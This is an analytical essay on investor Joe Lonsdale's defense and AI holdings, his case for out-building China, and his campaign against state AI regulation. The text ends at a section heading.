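# Joe Lonsdale on AI, national security and technological competition with China

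## Who is Joe Lonsdale, and what does he own in defense and AI?

Joe Lonsdale (born 1982 or 1983) is an American entrepreneur and venture capitalist. He co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, and he runs 8VC, an investment firm in Austin, Texas, that starts and funds weapons and AI companies. In essays, interviews and a podcast, he argues that the United States must build AI and military hardware faster than China does. This is an example of race framing, which describes AI development as a contest that either the United States or China will win. Lonsdale stands to make money if Washington takes his advice.

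Lonsdale studied computer science at Stanford, interned at PayPal and then worked at the hedge fund of Peter Thiel, a PayPal co-founder who became his mentor. Lonsdale, Thiel and three others started Palantir in 2003 or 2004 (accounts differ). PayPal had caught fraudsters by finding patterns in huge numbers of payments, and the founders thought similar methods could find terrorists. The CIA's venture fund, In-Q-Tel, invested early.

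An intelligence agency may keep phone records, bank transfers and travel records in separate databases, each in its own format. Palantir's software maps these records onto a shared model of people, places and events, known as an ontology, so an analyst can start from one phone number and follow it to a bank account and a flight. The same structure later proved useful for AI, and Lonsdale said in a December 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, that the company "got a little bit lucky" there. He credits Palantir with helping to block dozens of attacks and kill several thousand terrorists, but he offered nothing that would let an outsider check those numbers.

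Lonsdale left full-time work at Palantir in 2009 but kept a stake and an advisory role. He then co-founded Addepar, which makes software for wealth managers, and OpenGov, which makes budgeting software for local governments. He also co-founded Formation 8, an investment firm that broke up in 2015, and started 8VC that year with 15 of Formation 8's 25 employees. In *Our Duties as Defense Technologists*, a 2023 essay, Lonsdale wrote that he was not eager to found another defense company, but worry about Xi Jinping's China drew him back. 8VC now manages more than $6 billion, according to his own *Biography*.

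A venture firm like 8VC uses money from outside investors, such as pension funds and wealthy families, to buy shares in young private companies. It typically charges its investors about 2% of the money each year and keeps about a fifth of the profit when it sells the shares. It usually sells years later, when a bigger company buys the startup or the startup lists on a stock exchange. Until then, any gain is unrealized, and its size depends on what the next round of investors will pay.

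8VC also founds companies itself. In its *Build Program*, staff pick a gap in a market, or bring in an "entrepreneur-in-residence" who already has a problem or a technology in mind, and then help work out the strategy and recruit executives. The firm says it has founded 42 companies since 2018, in health care, logistics and finance as well as defense, and that Lonsdale is personally involved with each Build company. People involved at a company's founding usually pay far less for their shares than later investors do. 8VC's description of the program doesn't give ownership percentages, so readers can't tell from it how much Lonsdale would gain from a given contract.

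### The defense companies

The Pentagon buys most of its major weapons from primes, large contractors that sell it complete weapons systems directly. Lonsdale told the Hoover Institution that the old primes merged after the Cold War and became "very bureaucratic and slow." He wants new companies to take some of their business by selling large numbers of cheap autonomous drones, boats and vehicles, which navigate or fight with little or no human steering. He says the purpose is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would lose more than it would gain.

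Anduril is the best known of the companies he has backed. Palmer Luckey and three of Lonsdale's former Palantir colleagues founded it in 2017, and 8VC invested at the start. It makes drones, surveillance towers and the software that connects them, as well as underwater vehicles. Lonsdale said in late 2024 that it was producing 200 of the underwater vehicles a year in Rhode Island. He calls Anduril the most important prime contractor since Palantir and SpaceX.

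8VC helped create Epirus, which Lonsdale dates to 2018 and 8VC to 2017. Its weapon, Leonidas, fires microwaves that overload a drone's electronics. Many small emitters form the beam, and software steers it. Lonsdale says it can disable about a hundred drones at once. That would matter a great deal against swarms, because a defender who fires a missile at every cheap drone soon runs out. Investors valued Epirus at $1.35 billion in early 2022, and the Army gave it a $66 million contract for several Leonidas systems a year later, according to 8VC. Its customers also include the Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

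8VC has also invested in Overland AI, which makes self-driving software for military ground vehicles. In the Hoover interview, Lonsdale said that instead of sending Ukraine 30 tanks, of which by his count 21 were destroyed, the United States could send 30,000 intelligent, armed vehicles for the same money. Each vehicle would have to cost a thousandth as much as a tank, or about $10,000 if a tank costs roughly $10 million. That is very little for an off-road vehicle with sensors, a computer and a weapon. His figure of 30,000 is probably too high, though autonomous vehicles could still be worth buying at ten times that price.

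Chaos Industries, which develops radar for detecting drones and other threats, is a more conventional investment. 8VC led one of the company's funding rounds in 2022.

That same year 8VC founded Saronic, which builds crewless boats. The firm had brought in Dino Mavrookas, a former Navy SEAL who had moved into private equity, as an entrepreneur-in-residence. He and 8VC's defense team studied what the Navy lacked, decided to build boats, and hired executives from Anduril, Northrop Grumman and Tesla. Saronic's boats now range from the six-foot Spyglass to the 180-foot Marauder. Its main product so far is the 24-foot Corsair. The Maritime Executive pointed out in *Saronic Secures $392M Unmanned Vessel Contract from the U.S. Navy* that the Corsair resembles the small remote-controlled boats Ukraine has used against Russia in the Black Sea.

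The Navy signed that $392 million production contract in 2025, the same year Saronic raised $600 million at a $4 billion valuation, according to GovCon Wire. By September 2026 the Corsair agreement had grown to more than $400 million (MarineLink, *Saronic to Build Landing Craft Utility Vessels at Port Alpha Shipyard*, 2026). On March 31, 2026, Saronic (2026) announced it had raised another $1.75 billion at a $9.25 billion valuation, with 8VC among the returning investors. The research firm Sacra estimates that revenue rose from $12.5 million in 2024 to $200 million in 2025 (*$200M drone boats for Operation Epic Fury*, 2026). Investors therefore valued Saronic at about 45 times its estimated 2025 revenue, which makes sense only if they expect the Navy and other customers to buy far more than they have so far.

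In September 2026 the Navy awarded Saronic a production contract for the Marauder, after a trial in which, the company says, the vessel ran for eight days and completed more than 140 test scenarios without failure. Saronic did not disclose the price or the number of vessels, according to *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel* (Schuler, 2026). That month the Navy also chose Saronic as one of three builders of a new landing craft, who will share about $280.5 million to start construction. Saronic plans to build its share of the craft at a new shipyard in Brownsville, Texas, and to deliver the first in 2029.

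### The 500-ship forecast

Lonsdale said twice in the December 2024 interview that Saronic would build 500 ships in Austin the next year. "Boats" would have been more accurate, since the largest vessel Saronic had launched by then was the 24-foot Corsair. The figure of 500 was at the high end of the company's own plans. At the Corsair's launch, Saronic had talked of making "hundreds" starting in 2025 and having them ready for when Navy contracting "catches up," according to Breaking Defense's *Saronic unveils latest, largest unmanned vessel, with eye on mass production*.

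Saronic most likely fell well short of 500 boats. News of the Navy's production contract did not come out until August 2025, so the company would have had to build most of them before it had a large order or in the last months of the year. The Defense Post's report on the Corsair's move into production still described hundreds of vessels as a plan for the near future. In July 2026 the company put the capacity of its Austin site at thousands of Corsairs a year, as Schuler (2026) reported in *Saronic Launches 52-Foot 'Mirage' Autonomous Vessel as Production Ramps Up*, but that figure does not show how many boats were ordered or built.

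Sacra's estimate of $200 million in revenue for 2025 doesn't show whether Saronic met its target of 500 boats. If Saronic sold 500 boats and nothing else that year, the average price would be $400,000, which is believable. But a company that had met that target would have good reason to publicize it, and GovCon Wire's list of Saronic's 2025 milestones includes only the funding round, the Navy contract and the first Marauder hull.

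### The AI holdings

Lonsdale sorts AI investments into five layers: chips, data centers, companies that train models, software infrastructure for using models, and services that apply AI to a particular trade. He leaves data centers to his friends, and told the Hoover Institution that their spending makes computing cheap for him. He said the only new model company he would ever have backed was Elon Musk's xAI, but his remarks do not make clear whether he bought shares in it.

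In software infrastructure he named Palantir and Ollama, a tool that engineers use to run open models. 8VC also led a 2025 funding round that valued Cognition, which makes an AI software engineer, at $4 billion. Most of what he builds, though, is in services, where competitors are often decades old and slow to adopt new technology. His example was a medical-billing company with profit margins of 56%, against 15% to 25% for most of its rivals, which he took as evidence that it was two or three times as productive. The margins imply a smaller gain, because his company spends 44 cents to earn a dollar and those rivals spend 75 to 85, so it earns about 1.7 to 1.9 times as much per dollar spent. That is still a large improvement, but it has nothing to do with China. US policy on Taiwan matters much less to the billing company than to Saronic.

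### The conflict of interest

In the 2023 essay, Lonsdale himself wrote that a large financial interest in defense creates at least a perceived incentive "toward a more militaristic posture," that he had seen this many times, and that nobody is immune. He quoted at length from President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about the military-industrial complex. Under the rule he proposed, defense investors may promote technology that deters or defeats an enemy, but their advocacy "must not influence the posture of the country towards war," because that decision belongs to the people and their elected representatives. His own plan was to build companies quickly and then "exit them into good hands."

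He broke the rule within two years. On June 20, 2025, while Israel and Iran were at war and President Trump was deciding whether to join, Lonsdale went on CNBC and urged the US government to take military action, as Khan (2025) reported in *Palantir co-founder*. He said he had been told that American bunker-buster bombs work, and added that "you can always hit things multiple times just to be sure." The United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that weekend. Lonsdale's appearance was a clear attempt to influence a country's posture toward war, though there is no sign that it changed anyone's mind.

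When a larger war with Iran began in 2026, critics returned to the interview. Byline Times' *Palantir's Double Conflict of Interest in the War Against Iran* (2026) accused Lonsdale, Thiel and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, of calling for a war from which the company now profits. The charge is weaker against Lonsdale than against Karp, since Lonsdale stopped working full-time at Palantir in 2009. The article also emphasizes his remark that he could not wait to "invest in Iran," but in context he was talking about investing in a prosperous country under a new government, not selling weapons for a war against the current one.

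Saronic is a stronger example for the critics. Schuler reported that the US military used three Saronic Corsairs in July 2026 strikes on Iranian naval infrastructure at Bandar Abbas, which US Central Command described as the first combat use of American sea drones. A company that Lonsdale's firm founded has thus supplied weapons for a war with the country he had wanted bombed a year earlier. This shows that the incentive he described in 2023 applies to him, though it doesn't show that money influenced him in 2025.

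His comment on Venezuela is harder to judge. After US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Lonsdale shared a post saying that communists should be blown up and added, "Exactly. What did you think founding Palantir was supposed to be about?" *Palantir Created to "Blow Up" Communists*, on the Marxist site Politsturm, took this as a statement of the company's purpose. Maduro was already in custody, so the post could not have pushed the country into that operation. But Lonsdale was cheering on killing in general terms, and his comment fits badly with the essay, which says Palantir's purpose was to prevent another September 11.

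The best reply on Lonsdale's behalf is that he believed in defense before he invested in it. He helped to found Palantir although, by his account, some venture capital firms lectured him on how foolhardy it was, and he returned to defense when most such firms still scoffed at the sector. He interviewed the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado for his podcast while Maduro was still in power (*Ep 124*). His interest in deterrence also looks sincere, since in November 2026 he gave an episode to how Ronald Reagan's military buildup won the Cold War "without firing a shot." He is also a citizen, and a rule that silences everyone with a stake in defense would exclude many of the people who know most about it. Others in the business speak out too. Luckey publicly defended striking Iran early, as Bolt (2026) reported in *This Defense CEO Says Waiting to Strike Iran Was Never an Option*.

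Much of this is persuasive about why he invested, but less so about how the investments affect him now. Someone who bought shares because he believed in a threat will lose money if he later decides that he overestimated it, and Lonsdale himself warned of people who "may not even admit to themselves" what drives them. The appeal to citizenship is reasonable, but it replaces his rule with a weaker one that lets investors argue for war as long as the audience knows what they own. He also cannot defend the Iran interview as deterrence, which works by threatening force so that nobody has to use it. A defender would have to say that bombing the nuclear sites prevented a worse war later, which may be true but is still an argument for war.

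The rule also has a gap. It forbids pushing the country toward war but permits pushing the government to buy weapons, and a company like Saronic can grow rich in peacetime if officials are worried enough to place orders. Sacra traces the early demand for Saronic's boats to Navy planning for a conflict over Taiwan, and notes that Congress has since set aside $5.7 billion for autonomous vessels. Lonsdale told the Hoover Institution that he opposes most industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries through subsidies, purchases or protection. He made an exception for defense manufacturing, arguing that the United States would otherwise lose a war with China.

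## Why does he say the United States must stay ahead of China?

Lonsdale has made his case about China in pieces, over several years of essays, panels and podcasts. Put together, it has five steps:

1. Under Xi Jinping, China became an authoritarian adversary that steers top engineers into weapons work. Lonsdale wrote this in his 2023 essay on defense technologists.
2. Large numbers of cheap autonomous machines now beat a few expensive ones with crews. He argued this to the Hoover Institution in December 2024.
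3. The side that can manufacture more of these machines will deter the other, so Washington should support defense manufacturing even though he opposes most industrial policy. He said this in the same interview.
4. AI depends on chips from Taiwan, and losing the island would set AI back "five or 10 years." He gave that estimate in The Shawn Ryan Show's *#302 Joe Lonsdale* (2026), a podcast interview released in May 2026.
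5. Openness gives technology away. In July 2026 he claimed that Chinese actors mine US patent filings.

Lonsdale's argument resembles a Cold War one, in which the United States has to stay ahead year after year and neither side wins for good. He doesn't rely on the idea, held by many people who call AI a race, that the first country with a self-improving AI will pull away permanently. He told Ryan that explosive growth usually runs into natural limits, that AI probably won't improve exponentially forever, and that an AI takeover is a question for 10 or 20 years from now.

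### The duty to build weapons

In the 2023 essay, Lonsdale called Xi the most authoritarian Chinese leader since Mao and said the two countries were on a collision course. He wrote that China was "recruiting" many of its best engineers into defense, and that it wasn't clear they always had a choice, while many American engineers refused to do such work. In the panel discussion published as the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025), he recalled that when 8VC backed Anduril in 2017, people wrote to tell him he was evil and that they would never work with him again.

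In the essay, Lonsdale argued that the United States sometimes has to fight evil and can't defend itself without better technology than its enemies have, so technologists are obliged to take part. He wrote that without people willing to do the "dirty" work of defense, Americans would be speaking German, Russian or Chinese.

Lonsdale's description of China is mostly sound. Beijing has an official policy, military-civil fusion, of getting universities and private companies to share technology with the armed forces. Lonsdale gave no figures for how many engineers end up in weapons work, and coercion is harder to show. But his argument doesn't depend on coercion, because a missile is just as dangerous if its designer took the job for the salary.

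The argument is weaker when it moves from the country's need for engineers to an engineer's duty to work on defense. A country also needs surgeons, but that doesn't oblige everyone who could become one to do so. The country needs enough good engineers to work on defense, and pay and prestige may be all it takes to attract them. Lonsdale himself told the Reagan panel in December 2025 that Silicon Valley's reluctance was no longer much of a problem, and he credited the war in Ukraine and the success of companies like Anduril. An engineer deciding today whether to work on defense therefore has less reason to feel obliged than one deciding in 2017.

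The duty also depends on what the government does with the weapons. Lonsdale put the cost of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq at about $8 trillion and wrote that the public was still confused about what they had achieved. Someone who thinks those wars were a mistake could agree with everything he says about China and still hesitate to build weapons for the government that fought them.

### Cheap machines against expensive ones

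Lonsdale has become more cautious since he claimed that the price of 30 tanks would buy 30,000 small armed vehicles. In May 2026 he told Ryan that the price of one fully equipped tank would probably buy "several hundred" of Overland AI's vehicles, and he imagined 300 of them coming at him. If a tank costs $10 million, 300 vehicles for the same price would cost about $33,000 each, which is much easier to believe than the $10,000 implied by his earlier claim.

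He has made a similar claim about ships. In December 2025 he told the Reagan Foundation audience that a 180-foot autonomous ship could carry as many weapons as a destroyer more than 400 feet long, because it has no crew to house. By May 2026 he was saying the smaller ship had more weapons. This is almost certainly wrong. The Navy's standard destroyer is over 500 feet long and has at least 90 missile cells, along with the radars that guide the missiles. A ship's volume grows roughly with the cube of its length, so a 180-foot hull has about a twentieth of the space. Carrying as many missiles would leave hardly any room for engines and fuel. His better argument is that the Navy could buy many such ships for the price of one destroyer and could accept losing some.

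More generally, Lonsdale says in the Hudson Institute's *Defense Innovation and the New Cold War* (2024) that the new weapons are 10 to 100 times better per dollar. The strongest support for such a high number comes from air defense. He told Ryan that Chaos Industries had just proved a $5,000 interceptor, where existing ones can cost millions per shot. That would save a huge amount of money against cheap drones, but a $5,000 interceptor is unlikely to stop a ballistic missile, so the military would still need expensive ones.

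People who broadly agree with him tend to want a mixture of cheap and expensive weapons. Senator Tom Cotton, who sat beside him on the Hudson panel, said the United States still needs stealth bombers, aircraft carriers and submarines. Chris Brose of Anduril, who has a commercial reason to promote cheap drones, argued for a "high-low mix" in an interview with the Hoover Institution. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz called the changes in warfare substantial but cautioned that not everything has changed. Distance is one reason to expect a mixture in the Pacific. A Ukrainian drone may fly a few miles to its target, but American weapons have to cross an ocean first, and longer-range weapons cost more.

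Cheap machines seem well suited to protecting Taiwan. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told the Reagan panel that drones mostly favor the defender. He said an attacker traditionally needs about three times the defender's strength, but where both sides have drones the ratio is more like 20 or even 100 to one. Lonsdale similarly advised Taiwan in December 2024 to put tens of thousands of armed autonomous vehicles above, on and under the water, and to be ready to blow up its own ports so that an invader can't use them.

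He also wants AI weapons to need less human approval before firing. At the Hudson Institute he described a congressional staffer who had asked whether AI should be allowed to decide when to shoot, and said the question missed the context. He proposed having strategy game designers simulate a battle with China involving 6,000 small armed vessels, so that officials could see what happens when a human has to approve every shot and the enemy has no such rule.

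Such a simulation would probably show that the slower side loses, but it wouldn't test whether the vessels can tell a warship from a fishing boat in a crowded strait, because a game labels the enemy's units for the player. At the Reagan forum, Paparo gave a more careful rule. He would rely on machines most when they are defending against an attack, and keep human control over offensive operations.

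### Factories as a deterrent

Swarms of cheap machines only help a country that can keep replacing them, so Lonsdale also discusses manufacturing. He likes to compare the present with the Second World War. In the notes to a 2024 podcast episode, *Navy SEAL & Saronic CEO Dino Mavrookas*, he wrote that the United States built over 18,000 ships in 1943 and eight "last year," and that China now has 250 times the US shipbuilding capacity. He repeated the 1943 figure at the Reagan forum.

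The figure of 18,000 can only be right if "ships" includes many small boats. During 1943, the Navy's official count of its active ships rose from 1,782 to 3,699, and American yards delivered a little under 2,000 merchant ships. Most of the remaining 14,000 or so vessels must have been landing craft and other small boats. The figure of eight evidently covers only full-sized Navy ships, so the comparison greatly exaggerates the decline. Saronic's own 24-foot Corsair is smaller than the 36-foot landing craft included in the wartime total.

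The figure of 250 is close to an official estimate. A US Office of Naval Intelligence slide that became public in 2023 put China's shipbuilding capacity at about 23.2 million tons a year and America's at under 100,000, a ratio of at least 232. But most of that capacity is used to build commercial vessels such as tankers and container ships. The gap in warships is far smaller. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 157 Chinese naval launches from 2014 to 2023 and 67 American ones, a little over two to one. In a long war, China could turn some of its commercial yards over to repairs and military construction. The United States could then turn to Japan and South Korea, which have the largest shipbuilding industries after China's.

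China does lead in production, and by enough to worry about. It is less clear that the United States would therefore lose a war, as Lonsdale warned in 2024. A year later Paparo said he was confident that American forces would prevail, but was concerned about the toll of victory. Thomas Shugart, a former submarine officer who studies the Chinese military, told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was uncertain how a war over Taiwan would go.

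Factories also won't deter China if it expects to take Taiwan in a few weeks, because it would care about the weapons already in the Pacific, not what Texas could produce two years later. That is a reason to build large stocks early, which has proved hard. Replicator, a Pentagon program begun under President Biden, was supposed to supply thousands of cheap drones quickly for a conflict over Taiwan. Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser, warned at the Hudson Institute that failure would weaken deterrence by showing China that the United States couldn't deliver. Paparo said in December 2025 that the program was continuing under another name, but that progress was "not enough for me."

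Lonsdale himself pointed out another problem in May 2026. He said that most of the drones on both sides in Ukraine depend on Chinese suppliers, and that the United States refines too little of the rare earths used in drone motor magnets. An American drone factory is much less of a deterrent if China can cut off its parts. He approves of the Pentagon's investments in rare-earth companies, which shows how his exception for defense can grow. The same reasoning would justify support for steel, batteries and chips, and he hasn't said where it should stop.

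### Taiwan's chips

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Lonsdale doesn't think China could simply seize TSMC's factories and run them, because they depend on American designs and on machines from the United States and Europe. He told Ryan that an invasion would cut off the newest chips and set AI back five or ten years, but wouldn't stop the United States from building drones, whose chips are easier to replace.

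He didn't explain how he arrived at five or ten years, but the estimate is probably a guess about how long it would take to rebuild the factories elsewhere. AI wouldn't stop in the meantime. When a viewer asked about data-center chips wearing out after three years, Lonsdale replied that they aren't "totally useless" by then, so companies could keep running the ones they have and look for ways to use them more efficiently. TSMC also has a plant in Arizona, and Elon Musk has announced a huge chip factory in Texas, though Lonsdale warned that founders' schedules tend to slip by a few years.

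A stronger version of his argument would focus on the gap between the two countries. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing on chip controls said that Nvidia's H200 was six times better than the best chip available to China, and that China had no plans to match it for two years. Nvidia designs the H200 in California but relies on TSMC to make it in Taiwan, whereas China makes its own, weaker chips at home. A war that destroyed TSMC's factories would therefore shrink the American lead, even though it would hurt both countries.

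It's less clear that Lonsdale's weapons would prevent this. He said in December 2024 that Taiwan is very hard to invade and that China would more likely find some other way to "co-opt" it. If he's right, the danger to the chip supply comes mainly from political and economic pressure, which thousands of armed boats can do little to stop.

### Patents

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from using an invention for about 20 years, in return for explaining publicly how it works. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, and anyone in the world can read it online. But a US patent is enforceable only in the United States, so if the inventor has no Chinese patent, a company in China can legally build the invention and sell it there.

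Chinese engineers surely read American patents, as engineers everywhere read their competitors' filings, and doing so isn't theft. American companies can limit the damage by also applying for a Chinese patent, though enforcing it may be difficult, or by keeping the method secret instead of patenting it. The government can also order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publishing it would harm national security, and this power covers some of the weapons technology Lonsdale cares about most.

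Patents are probably a minor leak for AI, because an 18-month-old technique is often out of date and companies don't put their trained models in patent filings. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described a more serious leak at the Reagan forum. He said Chinese developers had distilled American models, meaning they trained their own models on the American models' outputs.

Openness also benefits the United States. Horacio Rozanski, who runs the contractor Booz Allen, told the same audience that some Silicon Valley companies now build on Alibaba's open Qwen models because they are cheaper. Lonsdale profits from this kind of openness through 8VC's investment in Ollama.

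### Losing, or dominant for 20 years?

Lonsdale's warnings of defeat seem to conflict with a claim that circulated after the Ryan interview. According to Shortform's *#302 Joe Lonsdale* (2026), a machine-made summary, he estimated that America's lead in military technology will last at least two decades. In the same summary, he also says the gap may close within 20 years.

He didn't make that estimate in the transcript, which is also automatic but much closer to his words. He mentioned 20 years in two relevant places. First, he said the United States was "way ahead" of Iran in AI but would "not necessarily" be in 20 years, and gave this as his reason for attacking now. Later he said that smashing Iran, while learning to use new technology, would make it a lot harder for China to challenge the United States "for the next 20 years." The second remark is a boast about the war's effects and doesn't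 predict how long a lead in AI will last.

Still, he sounded much more confident by 2026. In September 2024 he told the Hudson Institute that China was ahead in some areas of autonomous warfare. In May 2026 he told Ryan that the United States was "clearly going to be dominant" if it kept going. The change may be partly because he was arguing for more weapons production in 2024, whereas in 2026 he was defending a war that his host opposed.

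Both views can be right if they refer to different kinds of lead. The United States is probably ahead in using AI in combat. Lonsdale described software that combines hacked street cameras, payments and shipping records to find targets, and said that Israel hit 500 of them in the first 20 minutes of the war with Iran. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979 and has had no comparable practice.

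The United States also leads in frontier models, but for different reasons. Lonsdale told the Reagan Foundation panel that American companies made the breakthroughs first and that China is very good at copying them. He expects China to struggle to adopt AI because local officials own many of the businesses it would disrupt. That may be true in some industries, but it wasn't in drones, where the Chinese company DJI came to dominate the consumer market. On the Hudson panel, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, blamed American regulation for DJI's dominance, but DJI still had to outcompete everyone else, including its Chinese rivals.

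China is well ahead in factory capacity and in electricity, which both factories and data centers need. Lonsdale told Ryan that China has about three times as much power as the United States, which is roughly right for generating capacity. He added that the two were about equal in 1999, but the United States generated around three times as much as China then, and China didn't catch up until about 2011. The correct dates would have helped his argument, because they mean China built its advantage in half the time.

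Success against Iran is therefore weak evidence about a war with China, which could replace its losses much faster than Iran could. Lonsdale admitted to Ryan that the United States could use many more of some interceptors, and complained that it had wasted millions of dollars a shot on others. If a war with Iran was enough to strain those supplies, his 2024 warning is a better guide to a war with China than his 2026 optimism.

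## How has he tried to turn the argument into policy?

Lonsdale wants the government to buy more weapons but mostly to refrain from regulating AI. Since 2025 he has mainly opposed state AI laws, and he supports federal preemption, in which a national law overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. He also chairs a think tank that works on state legislation, has given money to two super PACs, and advised the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort first led by Elon Musk. China comes up much less in this work than in his speeches about defense.

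### Fifty sets of rules

In February 2025, Lonsdale warned in a Fox News op-ed that President Biden's approach to AI would continue in the states after President Trump had revoked it in Washington. He wrote that Texas, Virginia, Connecticut and Colorado had near-identical bills full of "fuzzy concepts" such as algorithmic discrimination. He blamed the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, citing the bill sponsors' connections to the group and the nearly $5 million in grants that federal agencies had committed to it under Biden. This evidence suggests influence but doesn't show who wrote the bills.

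Lonsdale took his theory from two economists. Friedrich Hayek argued that no central authority can gather all the scattered knowledge it would need to manage a complex system, and George Stigler argued that industries tend to capture their regulators. Applying both ideas to AI, Lonsdale expected officials to write vague rules for a technology they didn't understand, and the largest companies to adapt to those rules while smaller ones struggled. He added that fraud, defamation and revenge porn are already illegal, so a state worried about fake sexual images can update its criminal code without creating a new agency.

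Lonsdale asked states to restrain themselves in the op-ed, but a few months later he wanted Congress to make them do it. In *Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups* (2025), he backed a provision from Senator Ted Cruz of Texas that would have discouraged states from regulating AI by attaching a condition to federal funds. He wrote that state legislatures had seen more than 1,000 AI bills in a year, and that Amazon and Google can hire lawyers in dozens of states but a startup working on medicine can't. He noted that the Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, and argued that nobody would have put up with an internet that was legal in South Dakota and banned in North Dakota. States could still punish crimes committed with AI and let victims sue, but he opposed "50 different systems regulating the math behind AI."

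That essay has one sentence about China, which says Beijing would love to see an AI mess in the United States. Lonsdale then says the policy would be important "even without the China factor." The op-ed names China once, when describing the purpose of Trump's executive order. Someone who didn't care about China could accept nearly everything in either piece, so both depend on what he says about startups.

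The basic point about startups is right. If each state's law took $50,000 of legal work and 20 states had different laws, the bill would be $1 million. That could put a young company out of business, but it would be trivial for Google. The argument is strongest against laws like the one Colorado passed in 2024, which covered businesses that use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. Such a law could easily apply to the small service companies that 8VC likes to build.

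This argument is weak against the state laws aimed at the most powerful models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lonsdale wrote in the op-ed that "compliance drag" helps the largest companies even when a bill exempts some startups, but he didn't explain how a law that applies only to companies as large as Google could protect them. He might reply that big developers would pass the cost on to startups that pay to use their models, though a safety report costs very little compared with training a model.

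He also claimed that Big Tech companies are "thrilled" at the idea of a patchwork of state AI laws, but OpenAI and Google both asked the White House in 2025 to override such laws.

### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

The provision Lonsdale supported began as a ten-year moratorium, which the House passed in May 2025. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) explains that it would have stopped states and cities from enforcing almost any law specifically about AI. It covered "automated decision systems" as well as models, so it would have applied to a state's rules on how landlords or employers use software.

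Republicans had put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate but may contain only measures that affect the budget. So under the Senate version, states would have had to accept the moratorium to get new broadband funding. Senators also cut its length to five years and exempted "generally applicable" laws, those that treat AI like any other technology.

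Lonsdale assured readers that the new wording protected Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which lets artists sue over AI copies of their voices. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wasn't convinced. She tried to negotiate a compromise with Cruz, then offered an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1.

The margin makes preemption look more unpopular than it was. Once the provision was clearly going to lose, its supporters had little reason to go on record for it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Republicans tried again in November 2025 through the annual defense bill and failed. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Congress had not passed such a standard by early December.

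Bullock objected to the moratorium, though he agrees with much of Lonsdale's argument. He thinks that in an ideal world the federal government would be the main regulator of frontier AI, since the models cross state lines, and that regulating a technology too early can lock in bad rules. But he wrote that most of the state bills would never become law, and that the state AI laws then in force put no significant burden on developers. His main objection was that the moratorium would have eliminated a huge category of state law without replacing it.

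Bullock compares it with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. That law stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services," which Congress understood well by then, but left states free to deal with airport zoning or lost luggage. The split between state and federal authority over electricity also took decades to work out, and nobody could have settled it sensibly ten years after the first power stations opened. He would have Congress override state laws only where it has settled on a policy of its own.

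This seems the better plan, and it is compatible with much of what Lonsdale says he wants. If a federal law on how companies train and test frontier models replaced state laws on the same subject, it would eliminate the fifty systems regulating the math. But Colorado could still regulate hiring software, and the 2025 op-ed attacked that kind of law by name.

### A think tank that works through the states

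Lonsdale founded and chairs the Cicero Institute, a nonprofit in Austin that tries to change state law. It drafts model bills that legislators in any state can adapt and introduce, then supplies research and expert testimony to help them pass. A sister organization, Cicero Action, does the lobbying. The institute's best-known model bill bans homeless people from camping on public land, and Missouri and Florida are among the states that have passed similar laws.

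In a talk at a 2026 investment conference in Miami, Lonsdale credited Cicero with 87 laws in 23 states, achieved through "laboratories of democracy," according to a summary by iConnections, which ran the event. The phrase comes from an old defense of federalism, which holds that one state can try a policy and others can copy it if it works. The number is hard to interpret without a list of the laws, because a think tank can count laws it only testified for as well as those it drafted.

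Cicero's work on AI is less visible. Lonsdale writes in his essay only that the institute has been advising state lawmakers on how to "protect innovation" as they consider AI bills. He doesn't name the bills. He has also been pushing for health-care "sandboxes," which let companies test AI under relaxed rules, according to Podcast Digest's *Joe Lonsdale on AI, Defense, and American Optimism*, a machine-made summary of an interview with him.

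Cicero also gives Lonsdale access to senior officials. At its 2025 Courage Awards he interviewed Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and who, like Lonsdale, once worked at Peter Thiel's hedge fund. Kratsios said winning the AI race requires the right regulation, enough infrastructure, and persuading other countries to buy American AI instead of Chinese. He also called for a federal standard, arguing that a patchwork of rules holds back upstarts and entrenches incumbents (Lonsdale, in *Inside the White House and the AI Race*). Lonsdale makes almost exactly the same argument, but Kratsios may not have got it from him, since most of the industry was making it by then.

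Lonsdale chairs a group that celebrates state experiments, but he wants Washington to stop states from experimenting with AI rules. He admits he is "generally wary of increased power in D.C." He would probably answer that states should experiment with things that happen inside their borders. Missouri can decide how to handle its homeless camps, but if California changes how a company trains its model, people in all fifty states get the changed model. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz makes the same division. It would leave states as "laboratories" for many policies while Congress governs how companies design and develop AI. It compares this to the space race, when Texas and California didn't set America's space policy.

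That is a good answer for model training, but it doesn't cover the moratorium, which would also have blocked states from experimenting with rules on how local employers and landlords use AI. The House text exempted state laws whose main purpose was to remove obstacles to AI, so a state could have opened a regulatory sandbox but not passed a new safety rule. Lonsdale is more consistent about wanting less regulation than about which level of government should decide.

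His complaint about the Future of Privacy Forum has a similar problem. He accused the nonprofit of spreading near-identical bills through state legislatures, which is also a fair description of how Cicero works. He could argue that the two differ because the Forum received federal money.

### Leading the Future

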